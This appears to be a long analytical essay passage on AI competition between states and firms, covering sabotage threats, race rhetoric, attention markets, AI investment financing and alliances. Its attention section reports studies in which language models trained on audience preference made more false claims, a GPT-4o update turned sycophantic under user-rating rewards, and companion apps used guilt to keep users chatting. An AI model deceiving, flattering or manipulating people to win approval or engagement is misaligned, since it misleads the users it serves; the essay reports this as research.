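The threat can work only if a state detects the bid in time. A large data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose is not visible from outside. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that one country may secretly use computers in another, and that better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage to supply the missing information, and suggest inspections to make rival projects more transparent. Spies may well learn that a project exists, but it is much harder to judge how close it is to success.

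The saboteur also needs targets it can reach. A developer can spread its work over many sites and keep copies of a model, so that an attack delays it by weeks rather than years. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore propose a ladder of measures, from covert tampering with a training run to cyberattacks on power and cooling and then strikes on data centres. A state can repeat the lower steps if the first attempt fails. The higher steps do more damage but risk war between nuclear powers, so the proposal also calls for data centres to be built far from cities and for rivals to explain the ladder to each other in advance.

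Setting a threshold for attack is harder still, because AI improves gradually and the same model may serve hospitals and armies, whereas nuclear powers can recognise a missile launch. A threshold set too low would justify attacks on ordinary commercial research, while one set too high might be reached only when it was too late for sabotage. An advance warning helps only if both sides can recognise the conduct it forbids. This seems the most serious objection, because better spying or weapons would not remove it.

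All these conditions have to hold at once. If a state has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a bid in time, a 70 per cent chance of being willing to act and a 70 per cent chance of stopping the project if it acts, it will stop the bid only 44 per cent of the time. A rival that expected lasting dominance from success might well accept those odds.

The threat of sabotage can also expire. If B begins to move its data centres underground, A may conclude that sabotage would work this year but not next year, and so have a reason to act at once. Mueller lists hardening and concealment among the ways to discourage preventive attacks, and they may do so once complete, but they can encourage an attack while the work is under way.

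### How much a lead would be worth

Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a state has less reason to attack if losing the race would not leave it defenceless. A state could undo nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's weapons or with a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If it took 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, all of them would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The rival could make a first strike harder with decoys, submarines and separate communications, and could get around a missile shield by delivering bombs by undersea drone or smuggling them in.

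Fearon points to North Korea, which is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons, despite having a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States. By the same logic, a China or a United States that came second in AI could still defend its vital interests. He accepts that AI might help a state seize territory that is less vital, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

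Rendall and colleagues reply that a capability can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that people may be no better at predicting a superintelligence than gorillas are at predicting humans. This argument is hard to refute, but it does not show which precaution would help. The decision to launch a preventive attack depends more on what leaders believe than on which side of this debate is right. Mueller stresses that a state may attack because it fears a disarming strike that is in fact impossible.

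A second reason to doubt the value of a lead comes from the history of technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it throughout their economies, which takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically, which Ding attributes to the spread of new ways of making machinery across many American industries. Japan led in several branches of electronics in the 1980s, while the United States made wider use of computers.

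If AI follows this pattern, the first country to build a powerful system gets a head start on a long process of adoption. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual adoption would probably let other states keep rough military parity. In the two-period example, A has no reason to attack if slow adoption leaves it with a 0.6 chance of winning in the second period. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach artificial general intelligence first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. China would then do better to spy on American laboratories than to attack them, since an attack would destroy what it hoped to learn from.

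The historical cases may be a poor guide to some uses of AI. Factories had to replace their machinery to benefit from electricity, but an intruder can use a model that finds software flaws as soon as it is ready. AI might also do part of the work needed to adopt it. Ding's argument is therefore stronger for economic power, and for weapons that need factories, than for cyberattack.

Slow change is also dangerous if states cannot tell who is ahead. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence arrives is the main source of risk, because states may misjudge their rivals. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Openness would help whether the danger comes from misjudgment or from shifts in power, but speed could easily do harm, because a sudden shift in power gives the declining side its strongest reason to attack.

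## Competition for attention

Governments and citizens learn who is ahead in a new technology largely from companies, politicians and journalists who are competing for attention. The supply of attention is limited. Smartphones increased it by giving people something to do on bus rides and in queues, but once that time is filled, any extra time people spend on one app comes mostly from its rivals.

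Winning attention by harmful means creates externalities, because the public bears much of the harm. If an app keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning, the company earns the advertising revenue, while the family and the school deal with the results. Similarly, a false claim about a vaccine can harm people who never saw it.

A platform cannot observe whether a post informed anyone, so it measures clicks, comments and time spent. It ranks posts by the response it predicts, and publishers make more of what ranks well. This can favor false stories even if nobody prefers them, because someone who invents a story can make it as surprising as they like, while an accurate reporter is limited to what happened.

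A small advantage in attracting readers can compound quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exaggerated post draws 55 readers for every 45 that an accurate one draws, and that publishers divide each day's posts between the two kinds in proportion to the readers each kind drew the day before. If 5 per cent of posts are exaggerated at the start, 28 per cent are after ten days and 74 per cent after twenty.

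According to the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Facebook's ranking system began counting an angry-face reaction as five likes in 2017. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts drawing this reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. When Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and were just as active, so competition had not forced the company to keep the harmful weighting.

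However, ranking by engagement doesn't always favour inaccurate content. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on Facebook than those who kept the ranked feed, but saw more material from untrustworthy sources. Facebook was running emergency measures against misinformation in its ranked feed at the time, which may explain part of the difference.

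### Language models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used language models to reproduce the process by which measured audience reactions shape content. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements based on the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

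They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harms. The results below come from the variant with comments, which on average won more readers.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model (%) | Messages with misrepresentation or disinformation, before training (%) | After training (%) |
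|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The models were instructed to stay truthful, but false claims became more common in five of the six cases. Some of these claims were minor, such as a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 and a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no material. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

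If both candidates in an election trained their models this way, neither would gain votes over the other, and voters would get more disinformation from both. This is a prisoner's dilemma that also harms voters.

The paper's headline figures overstate how closely success and deception rise together. Its abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods, and the paired election figures come from different models. Some of the increases are also tiny in absolute terms. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to 27, which could easily be noise, whereas Qwen's false social media posts rose from 17 to 49.

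The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and education instead of life stories. The models won at least as often on average, and misleading sales pitches and populism rose again. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

People chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. The gain in appeal therefore carried over to humans, at least for sales, though the test did not show that false claims caused it. Real customers can also check claims and punish a seller who lies. Developers can block some of this training too. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, but they found no comparable block on sales or social media.

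### Persuasion and chatbots that hold attention

Evidence from real conversations is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 online chats. In the main studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes and rated it again. AI moved them about 14 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. By the same measure, ordinary recruits moved them 5 points, professional canvassers 7, and elite debaters 8, or 10 after coaching against the same AI. In a separate study, AI raised the amount people gave to charity from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

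AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. A campaign therefore gains little persuasive power by checking its facts.

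Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Participants were also paid for their attention, unlike voters. If a campaign drew 5 per cent of the public into such a chat, average agreement across the whole public would rise by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points months later.

Chatbot companies already have their users' attention, and people return to the chatbots daily. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the persuasive effects of repeated conversations accumulate. They also point out that if both sides in a campaign rely on the same models, the developer can favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue.

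Rewarding a chatbot for pleasing its users can make it sycophantic, even if no one intends that. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check.

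Some companion apps appear to use emotional pressure to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. But people stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Some tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app, so a firm that maximised the number of these messages could lose customers.

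OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, amid pressure for revenue, and said that it did not optimise for time spent. Advertising still changes the incentive, because heavier use gives a company more advertising to sell, whereas in a subscription business it raises the cost of serving the user. Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's statement because they cannot see what the company trains its models to maximise.

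### Influence operations

States compete for attention abroad, sometimes through influence operations, campaigns that conceal who is behind them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese officials spread the claim that Americans had brought the virus to Wuhan. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), the US military retaliated with fake accounts that disparaged China's vaccine in the Philippines. This competition between the two governments put Filipinos who needed a vaccine at risk.

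AI makes propaganda campaigns cheaper. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a website linked to Russia before and after it began using a language model to write articles. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

A convincing fake may still fail, and its maker may remain unknown. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fabricated news report showed the frontrunner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Disconnect's *Generative AI is a societal disaster* noted at the time that nobody knew who had made it. Connolly won easily. When a fake's maker is unknown, a government could retaliate against the wrong rival, as it could after a cyberattack.

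### How declaring a race can help to create one

Claims that a rival is pulling ahead attract attention and often money. The classic case is the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles around 1960. According to Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, the CIA expected in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 100 such missiles by 1960, and US Air Force intelligence expected 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960. Part of the error came from comparing what the Soviet Union could build with what the United States planned to build.

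The alarm strengthened the Air Force's case for more missiles and gave the Democrats an election issue. It also served the Soviet Union, because Khrushchev wanted his boasts to convince Americans of its power.

In October 1960 John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, told a television audience that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the head of the CIA had briefed him on Soviet missiles in July. Kennedy may have believed this claim about a Soviet lead, since the official forecast in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* was still 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The CIA's own draft *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that such estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it.

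The false gap probably enlarged the arms race. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted to match the Soviet force and had to rely on inflated estimates from the command that flew America's nuclear bombers, according to Gresham's historical account. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union, by then far behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to compensate, and then greatly expanded its long-range force. But the arms race had begun before the alarm over the gap, and the United States kept building after it learned in 1961 that the gap did not exist.

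In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of an AI race as a risk in its own right, alongside an actual race, which could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Such talk can lead to an actual race because rivals hear it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the United States had published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

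American firms had reasons to promote the idea. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he mentions China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials also use the race as a reason to limit regulation at home.

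A self-serving claim can still be true, and executives at several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. But a Transformer article notes that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and that its government has not gathered the country's computing power for such a project. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the article, so the article is not independent support for his earlier warning.

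### Voters, warnings and leaders

Competition for attention could raise the risk of a technology race by eroding agreement about facts. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Risk Symposium 2026* (2026) says AI-driven influence and disinformation are transforming how information circulates. However, studies of online misinformation have mostly found small effects. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter and found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure. They found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. In the Facebook experiment by Guess and colleagues, changing the feed had no detectable effect on political polarisation.

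*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) concludes that exposure to misinformation is low on average and concentrated among a fringe that seeks it out. The evidence mostly covers Americans before chatbots were common, and experiments that change individual users' feeds cannot measure the effect of changing everyone's. Even so, the evidence weighs against the idea that misinformation has already made it impossible for the public to agree on facts about AI.

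Competition for attention makes warnings less credible. A developer that calls its model dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) observed that potential revenue motivated some of those speaking about AI risk. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real, and a 90 per cent chance that a firm would warn of it if it were. If the firm would issue a false alarm only 10 per cent of the time when there was no danger, its warning should raise the official's estimate to 69 per cent. If it would do so 60 per cent of the time for publicity, the estimate should rise only to 27 per cent. One firm's exaggeration can therefore weaken another's honest warning.

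Race rhetoric also makes it harder for leaders to accept restraint. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a leader shows restraint if p, their estimate of the chance that the rival will do the same, is above one third. If criticism at home reduces the leader's payoff from restraint by c points, the condition becomes 5p − c > 3p + (1 − p), so p has to exceed (1 + c)/3. A reduction of 1 point doubles the required p to two thirds, and at 2 points even certainty that the rival will show restraint is not enough. Claims that the rival is racing also lower p.

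This effect can work through a few hundred officials and legislators who fear looking weak, so studies of voters' beliefs do not test it. The missile gap misled people with access to secret intelligence. Leaders can still resist the pressure. Transformer reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI even as American politicians attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with Chinese scientists.

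## Competition for capital

Investors are more willing to fund a developer they think is ahead, so a firm that wins attention can also raise more money. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, a few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet that run vast data centres and rent out computing power. Between December 2025 and July 2026, forecasts of their investment in 2028 rose from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion, according to Reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*. Better prospects for AI could explain that rise, but firms competing for a prize can also invest more in total than the prize is worth, even if each has judged its own position correctly.

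### The investment contest

The economist Gordon Tullock, in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), modelled contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize and the losers get nothing back. The contest works like the constructed example from the formal models, with money in place of speed: a firm's chance of winning is its share of everything the firms spend. Each firm keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected prize. With n identical firms and a prize worth V, total spending is

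X = V × (n − 1)/n

If each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, two rivals in equilibrium together spend half the value of the prize, and five spend 80 per cent. For a $1 trillion prize, each of five firms spends $160 billion for a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected profit is $40 billion. If all five spent $16 billion instead, each would have the same chance and an expected profit of $184 billion. But if only one firm cut its spending to $16 billion, its chance of winning would fall to 2.4 per cent and its expected profit to about $8 billion.

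In this version the total stays below the value of the prize, but fear of being shut out can push it above that. Suppose each of the five firms already has a business worth $500 billion, which survives only if the firm wins. Each has $1.5 trillion at stake, so together they spend $1.2 trillion competing for a $1 trillion prize. Each expects to end up $440 billion worse off, but a firm that stayed out would lose the full $500 billion. In May, an advisory panel to the New York Fed (2026) described a similar motive, attributing the large capital needs of firms that work only on AI to pressure to "establish or defend their market position".

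Spending also rises when a small lead brings a large advantage. In Tullock's general formula, a firm's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power r, and total spending is r times what it would be if r were 1. With five firms and an r of 1.25, they spend the whole prize. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve (Fed), has pointed to economies of scale in AI and said that the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market* (2026). He also said that competition could make AI cheaper and more widely available, which would shrink the prize.

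Investors can add to the pressure to spend if they reward firms for spending more. If every dollar a firm spends adds 20 cents to its market value, the dollar costs its shareholders only 80 cents, and total spending in the first example rises from $800 billion to $1 trillion. The evidence that investors reward spending in this way is weak. AI shares rose along with spending until the summer of 2026, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed part of the rise in share prices to good earnings.

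Unlike pure contest spending, data centres also produce services that customers pay for. Tullock's formula therefore applies only to the part of the investment that moves business from one firm to another, and people outside the firms cannot easily estimate its size.

### From company cash to circular financing

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their investment out of profits. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a shift towards borrowing as spending outgrew their usual investment. They borrow mainly by selling bonds. Their bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025, more than three times the average of the previous five years, according to Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (2026). The Bank of England expects more than $305 billion in 2026, which World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* puts at about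 8 per cent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit.

The Fed, which counts a wider group of borrowers, estimates that new debt tied to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (UA.News, *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*). Private credit, or loans from investment funds rather than banks, supplies a further amount that is harder to measure because the terms are often undisclosed.

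Companies can also add computing power without recording much debt. *How Tech's biggest companies are offloading the risks of the AI boom* (Weise and Tan, 2025) describes how Meta did this with a data centre in Louisiana costing almost $30 billion. Meta set up a separate company called Beignet Investor LLC, and the private credit firm Blue Owl Capital took on 80 per cent of the financing. The asset manager Pimco bought bonds that mature in 2049 and sold them to clients including insurers and pension funds. Meta builds the data centre and rents it through a series of four-year leases, which it can record as running costs.

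Meta may leave as early as 2033, when the bonds will still have 16 years to run. To reassure the lenders, it promised enough cash to effectively repay the underlying debt. Blue Owl might find another tenant or sell the building, so Meta could end up paying anything from very little to many billions of dollars.

In circular financing, suppliers fund their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, but it has gained no new cash, only a stake in its customer in exchange for the chips. This is a sensible way to finance a sale if the laboratory attracts paying users. Otherwise, the chipmaker loses both the value of its stake and the laboratory's future orders.

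In a speech on 16 November, Barr said that hyperscalers and chipmakers had put over $100 billion into laboratories and smaller cloud companies (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*). He considered this a small part of the investors' balance sheets but critical for the firms that received it.

Suppliers also guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller firms pledge as security for loans. If a supplier guarantees $5 billion and the lender can sell the chips for only $2 billion, the supplier pays the other $3 billion. The supplier is most likely to pay when there is a surplus of chips, which is also when its own sales are weak.

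### What the trillions count

The three central banks published their estimates within two weeks of each other in November 2026. The largest totals are mostly promises that do not yet count as debt.

| Total | Whose estimate | Firms covered | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $800 billion | Barr, for the end of 2026 | Seven | Debt on their balance sheets | Richter |
| Over $2 trillion | Federal Reserve | The same seven | Contracts with guaranteed payments, and guarantees of resale value | UA.News |
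| Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve | The same seven | The $2 trillion above, plus about $1 trillion of leases signed but not yet begun | UA.News |
| Over $4 trillion | Bank of England | Hyperscalers | Debt and off-balance-sheet commitments together | World Journal |

The Fed's seven firms are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The European Central Bank (ECB) added Anthropic and found $4.5 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, nearly four times its figure for 2025, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*. Anthropic's commitments explain part of the gap between this total and the Fed's $3 trillion, and the two banks may also have used different dates or definitions. Including both customers and their suppliers can also count the same project twice, for example when a laboratory promises to rent computers in a building that a cloud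 company has promised to lease.

Press reports differ on whether the Fed's $3 trillion figure includes the debt on the firms' books. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, includes the debt, whereas Barr treated it as separate. The components in Mint (2026), over $2 trillion of contracts and guarantees and nearly $1 trillion of leases, add up to about $3 trillion without that debt.

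Commitments to pay are also hard to compare with debt. The Fed's total does not discount future payments, so it counts $10 billion a year for 15 years as $150 billion. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, those payments are worth about $104 billion today. The total also includes the guarantees at their maximum, though most may never have to be paid. National Law Review's *Big Tech's AI Commitments* says that companies can cancel some contracts, and objects to comparisons with Enron, the energy company that hid its debts before collapsing in 2001. The AI firms disclose these commitments in their filings, and American accounting rules generally keep a lease off the balance sheet until the asset is ready to use.

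### If expected revenue falls

AI laboratories have agreed to buy far more computing power than their current customers pay for. If they cut their orders, cloud companies and chipmakers would lose revenue at the same time, and their shares would probably fall together. According to Reporter.gr, AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, up from a quarter in 2022.

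Lenders to smaller data-centre companies would be exposed next, because these companies depend on contracts with larger ones. According to UA.News, the riskier part of this debt may end up with high-yield bond funds, insurers and private credit vehicles. Investors who cannot tell which of these hold the bad loans may sell their investments in all of them.

Hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow to enlarge their bets, could then spread the fall to other markets. If a fund holds $50 billion of shares, bought with $10 billion of its own money and $40 billion of borrowed money, a 10 per cent fall in prices wipes out half its own money. To return to its original ratio of borrowing, it has to sell $20 billion of shares, which pushes prices down for everyone else. Schroeder reports that hedge funds' borrowing relative to their capital is at its highest since the Fed began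 collecting the data in 2013. The BIS warned in June 2026 that much AI funding now passes through such lightly supervised firms. Its representative for Asia told Wu (2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*) that a correction could move much faster than past banking crises.

Banks lend to many of these firms and funds. Mint puts the largest US banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion. That includes loans to utilities and to large technology companies that could probably repay them in a downturn, so the potential loss is much smaller than the total exposure. European banks get part of their own funding from investment funds, according to TechCentral.ie's account of the ECB review, and could lose some of it if those funds came under strain.

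Households would feel poorer as their shares and pensions lost value. If they cut spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, a lasting loss of $4 trillion would reduce spending by $120 billion a year. Britain has few large AI companies of its own, but in a Bank of England scenario of July 2026, a sharp fall in AI shares lowered British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Nearly half of the damage came through bond markets and 36 per cent through shares.

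There are good reasons to expect a milder outcome. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, observed in December 2025 that today's AI companies have positive cash flow, unlike many firms in the dot-com bubble, according to TVN24's *Wielki bank obawia się bańki i ostrzega przed "gwałtowną korektą"*. The hyperscalers do, but not every laboratory that rents from them does. Revenue has also grown quickly. Barchart's *How 5 Giant Stocks Are Causing a Potentially Nuclear Debt Headache* reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had cloud orders worth $1.45 trillion in early 2026. These orders are less reassuring than they look because some come from laboratories that the cloud companies themselves finance.

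Banks are in better shape than before the 2008 crisis. Barr was "less concerned about direct losses" because debt still pays for a limited part of the boom, and he called the large banks' capital a bulwark. The Bank of England was confident enough to propose lower capital requirements for British banks on the same day it warned about AI. According to Business Standard, the change would free about £100 billion for lending, but it would also leave those banks with less capital to absorb losses if the warning proved right.

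Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value in a single week in November 2026, though they later regained some of it. World Journal reports that some hedge funds made the swings larger by reducing their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited. Major share indices fell only 4 to 6 per cent over three months, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, so the episode provides little evidence of how the financial system would cope with a crash.

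### Fixed payments and the freedom to slow down

A firm that pays for its data centres out of profits can slow down and earn less for a while, but one that has promised fixed payments may run out of money. A hypothetical developer with $30 billion in annual revenue and $15 billion in running costs might lose $10 billion in sales by delaying a new model. Without fixed payments, it would still have $5 billion left. If it owed $12 billion in interest, rent and minimum purchases, it would be $7 billion short and would have to ask investors for more money before it had a new model to show them.

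Debt can also make a gamble attractive to shareholders. For example, a firm might owe $90 billion and be worth $100 billion if it waits. If it rushes, it has an even chance of being worth $150 billion or $20 billion, an average of $85 billion. Shareholders would have $10 billion if the firm waits but an average of $30 billion if it rushes, because they would get either $60 billion or nothing. Lenders would bear most of the loss if the gamble fails.

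Both arguments have limits. A developer that slows its research can use the freed chips to serve customers, and may even earn more in the short run. Lenders who expect a borrower to gamble can charge more or refuse to lend. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders have become reluctant to add to their AI loans and that some companies have shelved bond offerings. Higher borrowing costs would slow the race, at least among the weaker firms.

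Central banks have documented the size of the obligations, and Barr reported that the cost of capital had risen significantly for less creditworthy firms that depend on outside funding. Moody's, a credit rating agency, warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to replace loans due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica. The claim that these payments make developers less willing to pause is still an inference. OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against it, because the firm paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 despite having a $300 billion contract to buy computing power from Oracle. However, its pauses lasted only weeks, and much of the money under such a contract is due years later. A better test would be whether, among similar firms, those with larger payments release models sooner.

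### Subsidy and rescue

Governments pay for part of the investment because they want the industry located in their own countries. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories and added a 25 per cent tax credit. In 2024 China created its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Many American states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.

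In Tullock's contest, a subsidy that every rival receives benefits none of them. If governments pay a quarter of each firm's costs, the five firms raise their total spending from $800 billion to about $1,067 billion. Taxpayers provide the extra $267 billion, and each firm has the same chance of winning and the same expected profit as before. The public may still gain from factories that would otherwise have been built abroad. A subsidy for only one country's firms improves their odds, which gives other governments a reason to match it.

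Lenders charge a firm less interest if they expect the government to rescue it. A lender that sees a 4 per cent chance of default each year, and expects to lose half its money in a default, needs 2 percentage points of extra interest to cover the risk. If it thinks the government would repay it in half of defaults, it needs only 1 point. A firm with $100 billion of debt then saves $1 billion a year in interest.

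In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of chips. She soon withdrew the remark, Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. But a government that promises to let firms fail may change its mind when many are failing at once, and it has a further reason to step in if it believes it is in a race with a foreign rival. The United States had already taken a stake of about 10 per cent in the struggling chipmaker Intel in August 2025, largely by converting grants into shares. Still, weaker AI firms pay much more to borrow than stronger ones, which suggests that lenders do not expect every firm to be rescued.

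### The telecoms boom

American telecoms companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was doubling about once a year. Several companies laid fibre-optic cable along the same routes, each hoping to carry a large share of the traffic. Meanwhile, better equipment multiplied the amount of data that each fibre could carry. Equipment makers lent customers money to buy their products. Lucent, one of the largest, had committed about $8 billion to such financing by 2000. When customers such as the network operator Winstar went bankrupt, Lucent lost the loans and the future orders.

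An AI crash could resemble the dot-com crash or the crisis of 2008, depending largely on how much debt, including hidden guarantees, has built up by then. The Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time, but the recession of 2001 was mild and the banking system remained stable. The crisis of 2008 did far more damage because banks and other lenders had borrowed heavily to hold mortgages. The Fed's Barr compared hyperscalers' investment and borrowing since 2020 with the telecoms boom from 1995 and found that they had not yet surpassed it but "may do so soon", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

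Investors in fibre lost heavily, but the cables remained usable. Much of the fibre went unused for years, and internet companies later bought or rented it cheaply to carry video and other services. Investment that was excessive for shareholders therefore brought some benefit to the public.

After a crash, AI investment would probably leave less behind for each dollar spent. Chips make up most of a data centre's cost, and Barchart puts their usual replacement cycle at 18 to 36 months, compared with leases of 5 to 20 years. Buildings and power connections last much longer, though Barr warned that in some places the extra electricity might not be needed for years. For the first year or two, however, the chips would still be powerful, and they would be cheap. Developers that could not previously afford to compete might buy them, so a financial collapse could slow the leading firms while bringing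 new rivals into the race.

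## Competition for allies and rival technology blocs

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC relies on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. A state that wants to lead in AI, or to hold back a rival, therefore needs other states' help, and the United States and China compete for it. Theories of military alliances explain much of this competition.

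### Abandonment, entrapment and who pays

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder described two fears that allies have to balance. One is abandonment, in which an ally leaves or stays out when the fighting starts. The other is entrapment, in which an ally draws a state into a conflict over interests the state does not share. A firm promise of support makes abandonment less likely, but an ally that is sure of help may take more risks. A weak promise restrains the ally but may lead it to look for protection elsewhere.

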